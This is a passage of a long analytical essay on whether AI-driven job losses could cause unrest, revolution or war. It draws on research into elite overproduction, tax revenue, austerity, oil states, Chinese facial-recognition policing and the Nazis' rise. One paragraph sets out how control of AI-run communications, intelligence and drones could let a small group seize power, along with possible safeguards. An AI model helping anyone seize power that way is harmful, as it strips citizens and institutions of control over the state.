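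Campante and Chor also looked at changes of national leader between 1990 and 2009. A rise in unemployment of about six percentage points was associated with a 36% higher chance of a change, and about three-tenths of that increase depended on how fast schooling was growing. They warn that this does not prove cause, and the figure includes ordinary election defeats. They named one country outside the Middle East, Kazakhstan, that shared the Arab pattern of more schooling, few jobs and little democracy, and said unrest there would not shock them. Deadly riots broke out there in January 2022, though a rise in fuel prices set them off.

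A closer parallel to AI comes from China. For more than 1,300 years, young men had studied for the imperial civil service exam, the main route into the elite. The government abruptly abolished it in 1905. Each prefecture had a quota for how many candidates could pass the entry-level exam, so abolition destroyed more people's prospects in some places than in others. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, compared 262 prefectures and found that those with higher quotas per person were more likely to produce revolutionaries after 1905 and had more uprisings in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended imperial rule.

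Prefectures with high quotas might have differed in other ways, so Bai and Jia also used the number of small rivers in each one to predict its quota, and got a similar result. The effect was stronger where people had closer social ties, which supports the view that networks matter as well as frustration. The comparison shows where the revolution found supporters, but not whether it would have happened anyway. The candidates also knew that the government had closed their route to success, while the government's responsibility would be less clear to people who lose a career to AI.

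Two more recent protest movements had a looser connection with jobs, and neither led to a civil war. In September 2025, young Nepalis burned government buildings and forced the prime minister to resign, and at least 76 people died. In *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree*, Lichtenberg (2026) links the anger to youth unemployment of about 21%, but a ban on social media set off the protests, and the protesters were also furious about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. India's "Cockroach" movement of 2026 is closer to the Chinese case. It took its name from a judge's insult to unemployed young people and mainly protested against leaks of national exams, including the one that decides who can become a doctor. The education minister resigned in July.

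### From AGI to an American civil war

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, applies Turchin's theory to AGI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He argues that American workers have fared badly since the 1970s and no longer trust their government, but have lacked leaders. Universities already produce more graduates than the economy can use, and AGI would make large numbers of lawyers, analysts and programmers redundant. Some of them would turn against the politicians who had backed the technology and would easily win support among workers. If the government tried to crush the insurrections that followed, it could cause a revolution or civil war.

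Some of the starting conditions are in place in the United States. The share of Americans who trust their government has rarely risen above 20% since 2008, and Georgescu reports that the real earnings of men with only a high-school education fell by 11% between 1980 and 2013. But Americans have lived with these conditions for a long time without an organised rebellion. The evidence for a graduate surplus is less clear. Lichtenberg reports that about 42% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't need a degree in June 2026, slightly fewer than in late 2020, and Mounk cites an analysis that found no increase over three decades.

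AI has not yet displaced the people Heath is most worried about, who are mid-career professionals with contacts in the army or the civil service, such as 45-year-old prosecutors and bank managers. They would become a possible counter-elite only if they lost their jobs to AI. The young people now struggling to find a first job have few such contacts.

The alliance between professionals and workers is doubtful too. Heath admits that workers who have suffered from automation may enjoy seeing the well-off suffer from it. A builder whose legal bills have fallen has little reason to fight for lawyers. According to Mounk, most of Donald Trump's new supporters were working-class voters tired of a smug elite. Turchin could answer that Trump's circle is a counter-elite leading discontented workers. If so, it took power by winning elections, and its leaders weren't professionals who had lost their careers.

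Heath says least about how opposition would turn into war, but claims that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered some kind of political collapse. The figure probably comes from a database of historical crises that Turchin and colleagues built. According to the Wikipedia article *Elite overproduction*, three-quarters of the cases in the database ended in revolution, civil war or both. But these societies were already in crisis. If 100 societies came under the three pressures, 20 of them fell into crisis and 15 of those had a revolution or civil war, the rate would be 75% among the societies in crisis but 15% among all the societies under pressure. Nobody knows the real numbers, and few of the societies in the database were rich democracies.

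Campante and Chor's evidence suggests that liberal democracies are less vulnerable than other states, whereas Heath thinks they could be especially vulnerable because they are unwilling to purge or jail surplus elites. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had both large gains in schooling and high unemployment, and 13 of them changed their leader at least once between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight such countries in the Middle East did, and one of those was Iraq, after a foreign invasion. The first group was far more democratic, so voters could remove a government without overthrowing it. Chile's politicians similarly responded to mass unrest in 2019 with a referendum on a new constitution. *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) attributes the unrest to elite overproduction and people's stagnant relative incomes.

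Elections keep rivalry among elites peaceful only while the losers expect a fair chance next time. The most convincing part of the argument is Heath's warning that rival elites in a democracy may start using its institutions to suppress each other. The American Civil War began in a country with competitive elections, after southern leaders refused to be governed by the president who had won. AI could make such a breakdown more likely if it gave many capable people a reason to want the system to fail. Such a breakdown would also require a dispute over who may govern and armed forces willing to take sides in it, neither of which follows from unemployment.

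Heath also doubts that reform is possible, since the wealthy have usually blocked redistribution. Turchin is also gloomy about current American politics, but he pointed out in a reply to a reader that the country passed such reforms in the Progressive and New Deal eras without a revolution.

### What displaced professionals could do

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that professionals are better at organising than most displaced workers have been, but so far they have mainly organised within the law. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Lawyers and doctors have an even stronger defence, because governments already decide who may practise. Their associations could lobby for a rule that a licensed person must sign every contract or prescription. People who can protect their incomes by lobbying have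 little reason to risk prison. Jedlička notes that protests against AI are still too small to halt its spread.

This power may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people's interests largely because they needed people to take part. Professionals who expected to lose their leverage might therefore act while they still had most of it, though they would also still have salaries to lose.

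The best-connected professionals may not want to resist. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, estimate that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth both for earnings from work and for income from capital. AI might cut their salaries while raising the value of their shares. A younger colleague with student debt and no shares would take the pay cut without the gain. This could divide the elite, which Turchin considers dangerous, but the side that wants to keep the existing order would have most of the money and contacts.

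AI could also reduce the rivalry by making degrees less valuable. If a law degree no longer led to a good career, fewer people would want one, and in time there would be fewer disappointed lawyers. There is little sign of this yet. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) note in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education* that university participation in rich countries has reached record levels even though the advantage of having a degree has shrunk. Degrees also take years to finish, so universities could go on producing graduates for some time after employers had stopped hiring them.

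## Whether governments can keep order

Professionals displaced by AI could lead and organise an opposition, but most oppositions never bring down the state. In 1923, Germany had runaway inflation while French troops occupied the Ruhr. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* (2020) counts five attempts to overthrow the government that year, including communist risings in Saxony and Thuringia and Hitler's putsch in Munich. All five failed, mainly because enough soldiers and police obeyed orders.

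A government stays in power through money, consent and force, and can sometimes make up for a lack of one with another. An unpopular government may survive by paying its police well, and a poor but trusted one may need few police. AI could reduce both tax revenue and consent while making force cheaper.

### Tax revenue when wages shrink

Many governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labour earns 60% of national income, the government collects 0.30 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 24% of national income. If labour's share falls to 40%, it collects 0.30 × 40% + 0.15 × 60% = 21%. The government loses an eighth of its revenue with no change in tax rates, and national income has to grow by about 14% to make up the loss (24/21 ≈ 1.14).

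That would take nearly seven years at 2% annual growth, but less than a year and a half at 10%. A government could therefore run short of money if AI pushes wages down before it raises output, even if the country ends up much richer.

The government would probably also want to spend more to help people who lose wages. The table shows how much national income must grow to pay for this if tax rates stay the same.

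| What the government pays for | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| Its old spending | 14% |
| Its old spending and half of the lost wages | 32% |
| Its old spending and all of the lost wages | 38% |

Replacing all of the lost wages takes only slightly more growth than replacing half, because growth raises wages as well as tax revenue, which leaves less to replace. Once the economy has grown by 50%, total wages are back to their original level. But if some workers' pay rises while others lose their jobs, compensating everyone who loses income costs more than the table suggests.

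### What governments could tax instead

The obvious response is to tax wages more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how far that could go. Let *s* be the labour share, and let *ε* measure how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. The most that taxes on wages can raise, as a share of national income, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*).

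If *ε* is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, 33% when it is 40%, and less than 10% when it is 10%. Wage taxes could therefore in principle support a government through a moderate shift. But raising the maximum at a labour share of 40% would require a tax rate of 83%, and the tax would fall on the people AI was already hurting.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax (VAT), as the labour share falls. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy takes a fifth of what they spend. It has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. It therefore reaches the owners of AI companies when they spend their money, without discouraging them from investing it. The US government collects about a quarter of GDP in taxes. To raise all of this from consumption,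 it would need a rate of about 37.5%, well above any standard VAT rate in Europe. High rates also encourage people to evade the tax.

A consumption tax also falls on people who spend everything they earn, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, such a payment does not draw people away from crime or rebellion, but a wage subsidy does. Korinek and Lockwood similarly say that, as an exception, it may be worth tying payments to work if having a job makes people less likely to cause political instability.

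Consumption taxes would also help countries without large AI companies. The Philippines can tax what people there buy, including AI services from abroad, even though it can't tax the profits that American firms make by automating its call centres.

Other options depend on how AI companies make their money. A government can tax monopoly profits heavily without discouraging useful investment, if it can tell them apart from the ordinary return on capital. While people are still the main consumers, a tax on the computers that run AI would discourage investment. If a public fund bought shares in AI companies early, the government would gain if they became enormously profitable, without needing a new tax at that point. If AI companies reinvested nearly everything they earned, there would be little consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI capital itself, at about 4% a year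 in their simplest model.

Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the worry about the tax base is probably overstated and that governments shouldn't redesign their taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. The small job losses up to 2026 give this view some support. However, a consumption tax raises revenue whether people's income comes from work or from shares, so a government can shift towards one without knowing whether Long is right. Making that shift quickly is harder. Most rich countries already have a VAT they could raise, but the United States has no national VAT.

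### Budget cuts and unrest

A government that can't or won't raise taxes has to borrow or cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth examined what happened after such cuts in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They used a database compiled from *New York Times* articles to add up the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in each country each year.

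When government spending was rising as a share of GDP, countries averaged just under 1.4 incidents of unrest a year. Small cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 in years with cuts of 5% or more. Tax increases had little or no effect on unrest.

Ponticelli and Voth found that budget cuts mattered more than the state of the economy, although the two are hard to separate because governments often cut spending in recessions, which could cause unrest by themselves. For a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, their estimates imply about 0.1 incidents of unrest a year if the government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and 0.7 if it cuts by 10%. If the economy shrinks by 10% and the cut stays at 1%, the estimate is only about 0.3. A budget cut is plainly a politician's decision, whereas few people in the American experiment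 on layoffs thought the government could have prevented job losses to machines.

To separate the effect of cuts from other causes, Ponticelli and Voth also predicted each country's spending from what its neighbours had done the year before, since governments copy each other. By this estimate, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simpler analysis. They think the simpler figure is too low because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That is plausible, but it may not account for all of a tenfold difference. Neighbouring countries also share crises, and the method may not fully remove their effects. The evidence that large cuts increase unrest is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

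Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, riots and strikes. Revolutions and attempted revolutions were rare throughout, at about one every 18 years in each country. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in full democracies. In less democratic countries, people may have been too afraid to protest, or newspapers may not have reported the protests that happened.

In the tax example, revenue falls by 3% of national income, which is about the size of cut at which incidents became twice as common. If the fall took ten years, the government could cut spending by 0.3% of national income a year, which had no visible effect in Europe. If it took a year or two, a government that refused to raise taxes or borrow would have to make cuts in the dangerous range. Rapid growth would reduce the danger. Spending can fall from 24% to 21% of a growing economy without anyone losing a pension or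 a hospital, and people would probably react less to that than to an actual cut.

The finding on tax increases suggests that raising taxes is safer than cutting services. But the data stop in 2008, ten years before a planned fuel tax set off France's yellow-vest protests, and they don't cover any change as large as replacing a country's main source of revenue.

### Whether transfers keep the peace

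In the European data, years in which spending rose had no less unrest than years with small cuts, so extra spending would not necessarily prevent unrest. People seem to react more to losing something they already have than to getting something new. This favours unemployment insurance and similar programmes that are already in place before a shock and pay out automatically. In France in 1995 and Italy in 1994, protests surged within weeks of governments announcing cuts, much sooner than most parliaments could design a new benefit.

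Direct evidence that transfers reduce unrest is harder to get, because governments often spend most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make transfers look useless, or even harmful, when they were working. Evidence from India's rural employment guarantee avoids some of this problem, because the program weakened the link between failed monsoons and insurgent violence, and monsoons fail regardless of where governments spend. But the program offered work to poor villagers, and no comparable study shows how monthly payments would affect unemployed programmers in Paris or Chicago.

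People also have to believe that payments will continue. A generous benefit that the next government could abolish does little to reassure a 30-year-old who expects never to work again.

### Why rulers share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that Britain's rulers extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 because they feared revolution. The rulers did this even though the new voters could be expected to tax them, and taxes did rise from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, promising to share the wealth would not have been enough to prevent a revolution, because the rulers could have broken the promise once the threat had passed (the commitment problem).

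Their model has a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that can revolt only in some years, such as when a crisis has weakened the government. Suppose each poor person earns 50 a year, or 70 with the highest transfers the elite can afford. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave each of them with 60 a year permanently. When a revolt is possible, the elite can pay the transfers, but the poor know it will stop as soon as the danger passes.

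If revolt is possible in one year out of four, the poor can expect an average of about 55 a year from transfers (50 + 20 × 0.25). That is less than 60, so they revolt unless the elite offers something better. The elite can offer them the vote, and as the majority they will then choose the highest transfers every year and get 70. The elite would rather pay 70 every year than lose everything.

If revolt is possible in three years out of four, the poor can expect about 65 from transfers alone, so they have no reason to revolt and the elite keeps its power. The elite has to share power when the threat is only occasional. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a constant threat may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

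The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that every revolution succeeds, the poor all act together, and nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class helped spread democracy, though they think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The rulers of these four countries had reason to fear that theirs would be next.

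Most of the countries where AI could soon displace many workers are already democracies, so their citizens have the guarantee that British workers lacked in 1830, the vote, but it could be weakened. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. If most income went to the owners of AI, voters would want to redistribute more of it, and the owners would have more to gain from weakening elections. They could also do this legally, by paying for lobbyists and campaigns.

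### When strikes stop working

Workers can put pressure on a government by striking as well as by voting. In 1995, French civil servants and public utility workers went on strike against the government's planned cuts, and within weeks the government dropped its main pension reforms. The strike worked because the country needed the strikers' labor.

If AI could do most office work, a strike by office workers would cost their employers little and might encourage them to automate the remaining jobs. Train drivers, dockers and electricians would keep their power to cause disruption for longer, because AI has so far replaced little physical work. A few thousand electricians can cause more disruption than a million clerks. But these workers would have to be willing to strike for people in other occupations, whose troubles may not affect their own pay. If robots take over physical work too, they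 will also lose that power.

Rulers have also needed large numbers of people to fight and keep order. A government that depends on conscripts has to worry about what their families think. Crowds are safer when the soldiers facing them may refuse to shoot, and Dafoe warned in 2018 that robots could remove this protection. Police forces already need fewer people for some kinds of surveillance. In China, police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks.

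In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if revolt becomes rarer but remains possible, temporary payments become less convincing, and the elite has to share power or face a revolution when the chance comes. If revolt becomes impossible, the elite doesn't have to offer anything, so an authoritarian government could be stable while most of its people were poor and angry. Before revolt became impossible, however, people losing their power would have the same reason to act early as Powell's declining states.

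### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy with countries that depend on oil. Most governments need productive citizens to tax, so they have a reason to provide schools, roads and courts. A government funded by oil can neglect all of these and still grow rich. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on governments that come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies. They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's because AI can replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers and, unlike oil, won't run out.

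One suggested warning sign is where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the tax example, capital's contribution rises from 25% of revenue to about 43%. This is less dangerous than it looks, because capital income goes to everyone with a pension fund as well as to a few AI companies.

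Oil states have fared very differently. Using research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, Drago and Laine contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to a credible threat of revolt in Oman, which led its ruler to use public services to win people over. Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict this. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the government could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

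Norway has done much better than either, with a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Starting conditions also matter in a model described by Princeton University, in which regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. But the model also suggests that outside shocks can push a healthy, diversified economy into a dependence on one resource that it may be unable to get out of.

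One reader on the online forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, two of the examples in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of institutions. Another thought that the economic effects were weak and slow, and that people were more likely to lose power through an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying. A defender of the essays replied that coups and lobbying both become easier once people no longer matter to the economy.

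The reply is reasonable, but the first objection is strong. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better pair than Norway and Congo, though two countries still can't establish a general rule. The same discussion also quotes research on how Latin American governments paid for wars, which offers some broader historical support. In Europe, wars forced many governments to build tax systems and deal with the people they taxed. Peru instead sold guano, a fertiliser, and abolished other taxes. By 1900, Chile got half its revenue from nitrates and iodine.

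AI also differs from oil in ways that could protect people. Oil states can sell to foreigners without depending on their own citizens' spending, but an AI company in the United States earns much of its money from American customers. Most countries that lead in AI, with China the main exception, are democracies with many other industries, as Norway was when it found oil.

Even if the comparison with oil states is right, it is stronger evidence that governments would neglect their citizens than that war would follow. Oil-producing Oman had the same sultan for almost fifty years, and Equatorial Guinea, another oil producer, has had the same president since 1979. The link between oil prices and fighting also may not apply to AI, because data centres are much harder to loot than oil.

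### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on AI and repression. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area that normally contains several counties) was one standard deviation higher, its police and security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

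It is harder to tell whether facial recognition software reduced protest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are. When people elsewhere in China are already protesting, local weather helps determine which towns join in. The researchers tested whether weather that favours protest had less effect in places that already owned more facial recognition.

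An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. When an area had more of both the software and the cameras, that effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that it matters whether the police can identify the people they film. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies also made no difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

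Although the weather is random, purchases of facial recognition are not, and police who buy it may be tightening control in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these, including police hiring, and got nearly the same result. Their main estimate for the software alone is only weakly significant, but their estimate for software and cameras together is firmer. They also caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. Reducing unrest by a quarter or a half still leaves a good deal of it, though the data end in 2020 and the software has improved since.

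The same study shows why this technology is likely to spread. Companies that won security contracts in areas with unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including some for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments facing unrest can therefore buy technology that Chinese police forces helped fund.

### Quiet streets and legitimacy

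Beraja and colleagues counted incidents of unrest but did not measure what people thought of their government. People may stay at home because a camera might recognise them and still be just as unhappy with the government. Surveillance could even reduce the government's legitimacy if people resent being watched, or if the government stops dealing with the complaints that used to lead them to protest.

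Surveillance that deters protest deprives governments of information. Some researchers think that reports of local unrest help China's central government find out what local officials are hiding. If people are too frightened to protest, the government may not learn that a policy has failed, and citizens may not realise how many others share their anger. Opposition can then appear suddenly. East Germany's secret police watched people closely for decades, yet the government collapsed within months once large crowds gathered in 1989 and the security forces held back. Facial recognition might have helped the police arrest the first demonstrators, but it would not have made anyone more willing to defend the government.

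Surveillance probably makes small protests less common but may make a rare, large crisis worse. Nobody has measured the second effect, because such crises are too rare to study the way Beraja and colleagues studied ordinary unrest. A government short of money may still find surveillance attractive, since it costs less than a welfare state and works sooner.

AI could also make it easier for a small group to seize power. Coup leaders normally need the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn the government. If AI systems ran communications, intelligence and armed drones, a few people who controlled those systems could need far less help. A president or general with legal access to the systems would be best placed to seize power this way, and in a nuclear state would also gain command of the nuclear weapons. This forecast is based on how past coups have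 failed, and there is no known case of AI deciding the outcome of a coup. Defenders could also use AI, for example to spot suspicious orders, and a government could divide control of its systems among rival agencies. Requiring several people to approve an order would help only if the head of government could not remove the requirement.

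## From crisis at home to war abroad

A government that survives a crisis at home, or one that the crisis put in power, can still take the country into a war. A leader in trouble may start a foreign quarrel to distract people, or the crisis may bring in leaders who already wanted to fight. A leader who wants a distraction would be expected to act while unpopular, whereas one set on conquest may wait until the economy and the army have recovered. Disorder can also make a country look weak enough to attack, or give its neighbours a reason to send troops.

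People who worry that economic upheaval could lead to war usually have the 1930s in mind, when the Great Depression came shortly before the Second World War. For the Depression to have caused the war, it had to increase the vote for extremists, those votes had to put them in office, and they then had to choose war.

### The Depression and the extreme right

Germany is the best-known case of a slump producing extremism, but it was unusual in many ways. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines whether other countries followed the same pattern, using the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. The average vote share of parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, mainly fascists and communists, rose from under 4% in the last election before the Depression to a later peak of almost 11%.

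The extreme right gained far more in some countries than in others.

| Countries | Rise in the extreme-right vote after 1929 |
|---|---|
| On the losing side in the First World War (leaving out Germany) | More than 8 percentage points |
| Neutral or on the winning side | 2.5 points |
| Already democratic before 1914 | Less than 1.5 points |

Electoral rules probably mattered, since extreme-right parties tended to do worse where a party needed a larger share of the vote to enter parliament. Religious and ethnic divisions made no clear difference.

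A single bad year also had no reliable effect. Poor growth over three years or more helped the extreme right, but had little effect in countries that had been democratic before 1914. The communist vote did not respond to growth. One reason may be that Moscow had ordered communist parties in 1928 to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances, while fascists promised to intervene in the economy immediately.

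The slump accounts for only part of the Nazis' rise. The German economy grew by about 18% over the three years to 1928, then shrank by about 16% over the three years to 1932. According to estimates by de Bromhead and colleagues, a change of that size would add 4.7 percentage points to the extreme-right vote in an average country, or 7.8 points in one without a democratic past. In Germany that vote rose by 40 points, or by 19 if two older nationalist parties, which lost many voters to the Nazis, are counted as extreme throughout. Even the 7.8-point estimate would account for less than half of the 19-point rise.

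The importance of long slumps is bad news for an AI transition, because displaced workers might wait much longer than three years for things to improve. But these estimates measure hard times by GDP, which AI could raise while wages fell. Nobody knows whether voters would react to falling wages in a growing economy as they did to the Depression. The resilience of the older democracies is more encouraging, but it may not last in a country such as the United States, where most people no longer trust the government.

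### Who turned to the Nazis

In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated how different groups voted between 1924 and 1933. The unemployed mostly turned to the Communists, or in Protestant areas also to the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among people who had become poorer but were unlikely to lose their jobs, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, domestic workers and people who worked for relatives. Unemployment insurance did not help shopkeepers who had lost their customers, and the Communists' plans to abolish private property threatened them. In Catholic areas, many domestic workers stayed with the Centre Party, which had the Church's support.

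Nobody surveyed these voters, so King and colleagues had to estimate each group's vote from local totals, which requires strong assumptions. Their figures for July 1932 imply that more than 90% of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi, which is hard to believe. But other researchers have also found, as they did, that the unemployed leaned towards the Communists.

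If AI has similar effects, the most important political reaction might come from people who are never counted as unemployed and so would not receive unemployment benefits, such as a freelance translator whose rates have halved or the owner of a small accounting firm.

The political effects of a crisis also depended on whom people blamed. Germany's second-largest bank, Danatbank, failed in July 1931. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* compares cities where firms depended on the bank with cities where they did not. Incomes fell by 14% on average, and by about 8 percentage points more in the exposed cities. By July 1932, the Nazi vote share had also risen by up to 2.9 percentage points more there. In exposed towns with a long history of antisemitism, the extra gain was about 6 points. Nazi support had not been growing faster in the exposed cities before the bank failed, so the failure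 probably caused the extra gains.

Dresdner, another big bank, failed and did similar economic damage, but the Nazis gained far less from it. The press had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazis used the case as supposed proof that Jews controlled finance. The same loss of income could therefore have different political effects depending on whom people blamed. This matters for war because many countries would lose work to foreign AI companies, and their politicians could blame a foreign power.

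The German government also made matters worse. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree, partly hoping that visible suffering would persuade other countries to cancel Germany's war reparations. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) used data from about a thousand districts and a hundred cities, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a rise of between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote. The link also appeared between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets. Cuts to health and welfare seem to have done the most political damage. Where these cuts were deeper, death rates and the Nazi vote both rose more.

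Tax increases won votes for the Nazis too. Ponticelli and Voth found that higher taxes had little effect on riots and strikes in Europe, but people who don't riot over a tax may still vote against the government that imposed it. Brüning's income tax increases were proportionally largest for people on low incomes. A government replacing lost wage taxes during an AI transition would have good reason to avoid increases that fall most heavily on the same group.

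These local comparisons show why the Nazis did better in some places than in others, but not how many votes the party would have won if no bank had failed or if Brüning had borrowed more. Some effects of the crisis reached every town in Germany, and comparing towns can't measure those.

### From the ballot box to the war

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. King and colleagues report that Nazi support fell from 31.1% of eligible voters in July 1932 to 26.5% in November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after conservative politicians persuaded him that they could control Hitler. Without the slump, the Nazis would probably have been too small a party for anyone to need. Even with the slump and the votes the Nazis won, Hindenburg and the few politicians around him could have kept Hitler out of office.

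The link between the Depression and the invasion of Poland in 1939 is even less direct. By then Germany had a shortage of workers, largely because of rearmament, so Hitler had no need to distract the unemployed. He had already written in the 1920s about conquering land in eastern Europe. Economic conditions may have affected the timing, since rearmament was straining Germany's supplies of raw materials and foreign currency, but they do not explain the aim. The Depression made war more likely mainly by helping Hitler, who already wanted one, come to power.

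Most countries hit by the Great Depression did not start a war. The United States suffered an economic decline comparable to Germany's, but its voters elected Franklin Roosevelt. Extreme-right parties also grew in Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Romania, but none of these countries had the means to fight a great power. Germany had a large industrial economy, and many Germans resented their country's defeat in 1918.

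Italy and Japan, the other two main aggressors, fit this explanation less well. Mussolini took power in 1922, seven years before the Depression began. In Japan, the Depression ruined many silk farmers and discredited the civilian politicians who might have restrained the army. That made it easier for army officers to seize Manchuria in September 1931 without the government's permission. But officers from the same army already hoped to take control of Manchuria in 1928, when they assassinated its ruler.

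### Democracies in transition

Weimar Germany had been a democracy for only about fourteen years when Hitler took office. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder think Germany's case is part of a wider pattern. In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), they argued that countries becoming more democratic are more likely to go to war than countries with stable political systems. They later narrowed the claim to countries that stop partway to democracy and have weak institutions.

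Their explanation is that when more people can vote, army officers, landowners and officials from the old regime need popular support to keep their positions. Nationalism can win them votes without requiring them to give up land or power. Rival politicians then have to sound just as patriotic, and weak parties, courts and newspapers do little to correct false claims about foreign threats. Leaders may make promises they can't drop without losing office.

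In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009), Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson tested the later version of the claim. They found that few countries had both incomplete democracy and very weak institutions, and that the statistical link to war depended heavily on the wars that broke up the Ottoman Empire before 1914. A weak state may also be too disorganised to attack anyone. The explanation is still plausible for particular countries, but there is little basis for treating it as a general law.

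In rich countries, AI would be more likely to weaken an existing democracy than to create a new one. Mansfield and Snyder's 1995 study also linked moves towards autocracy to war, though less strongly than moves towards democracy. Their explanation might still apply, because AI company owners or their political allies could use nationalism to win over voters who would otherwise demand redistribution.

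### Picking a quarrel abroad

A diversionary war is a foreign conflict that a leader begins or escalates to distract people from trouble at home. The idea is at least as old as Shakespeare, whose dying Henry IV tells his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". Jonathan Powell (2014) introduces the subject with this line in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*.

Fearon's bargaining model shows how large a leader's political benefit from war must be to rule out a peaceful deal. In the even match between A and B, where war costs each side 0.1, both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. Suppose A's leader would also get a political benefit from the fighting itself, worth *g* on the same scale. The leader will now refuse anything below 0.4 + *g*. B can still offer up to 0.6, so a peaceful deal exists unless *g* is greater than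 0.2, the combined cost of the war. If A's soldiers and taxpayers bear all of A's costs and the leader ignores those costs, the leader's minimum rises to 0.5 + *g*, and a benefit greater than 0.1 is enough to rule out a deal.

If the model is right, leaders looking for a distraction are more likely to choose weak opponents, or threats and skirmishes that do little damage. A war between nuclear powers could be so destructive that no boost in the polls would make up for it. A leader might still stage a small crisis with another nuclear power and then lose control of it.

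Researchers have studied for decades whether domestic unrest makes leaders more likely to use force abroad, and *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel, 2010) describes the results as mixed and often contradictory. This is partly because other governments can see when a leader is in trouble and may avoid giving that leader an excuse for conflict. In that case, unrest would tempt leaders to use force, but few conflicts would follow.

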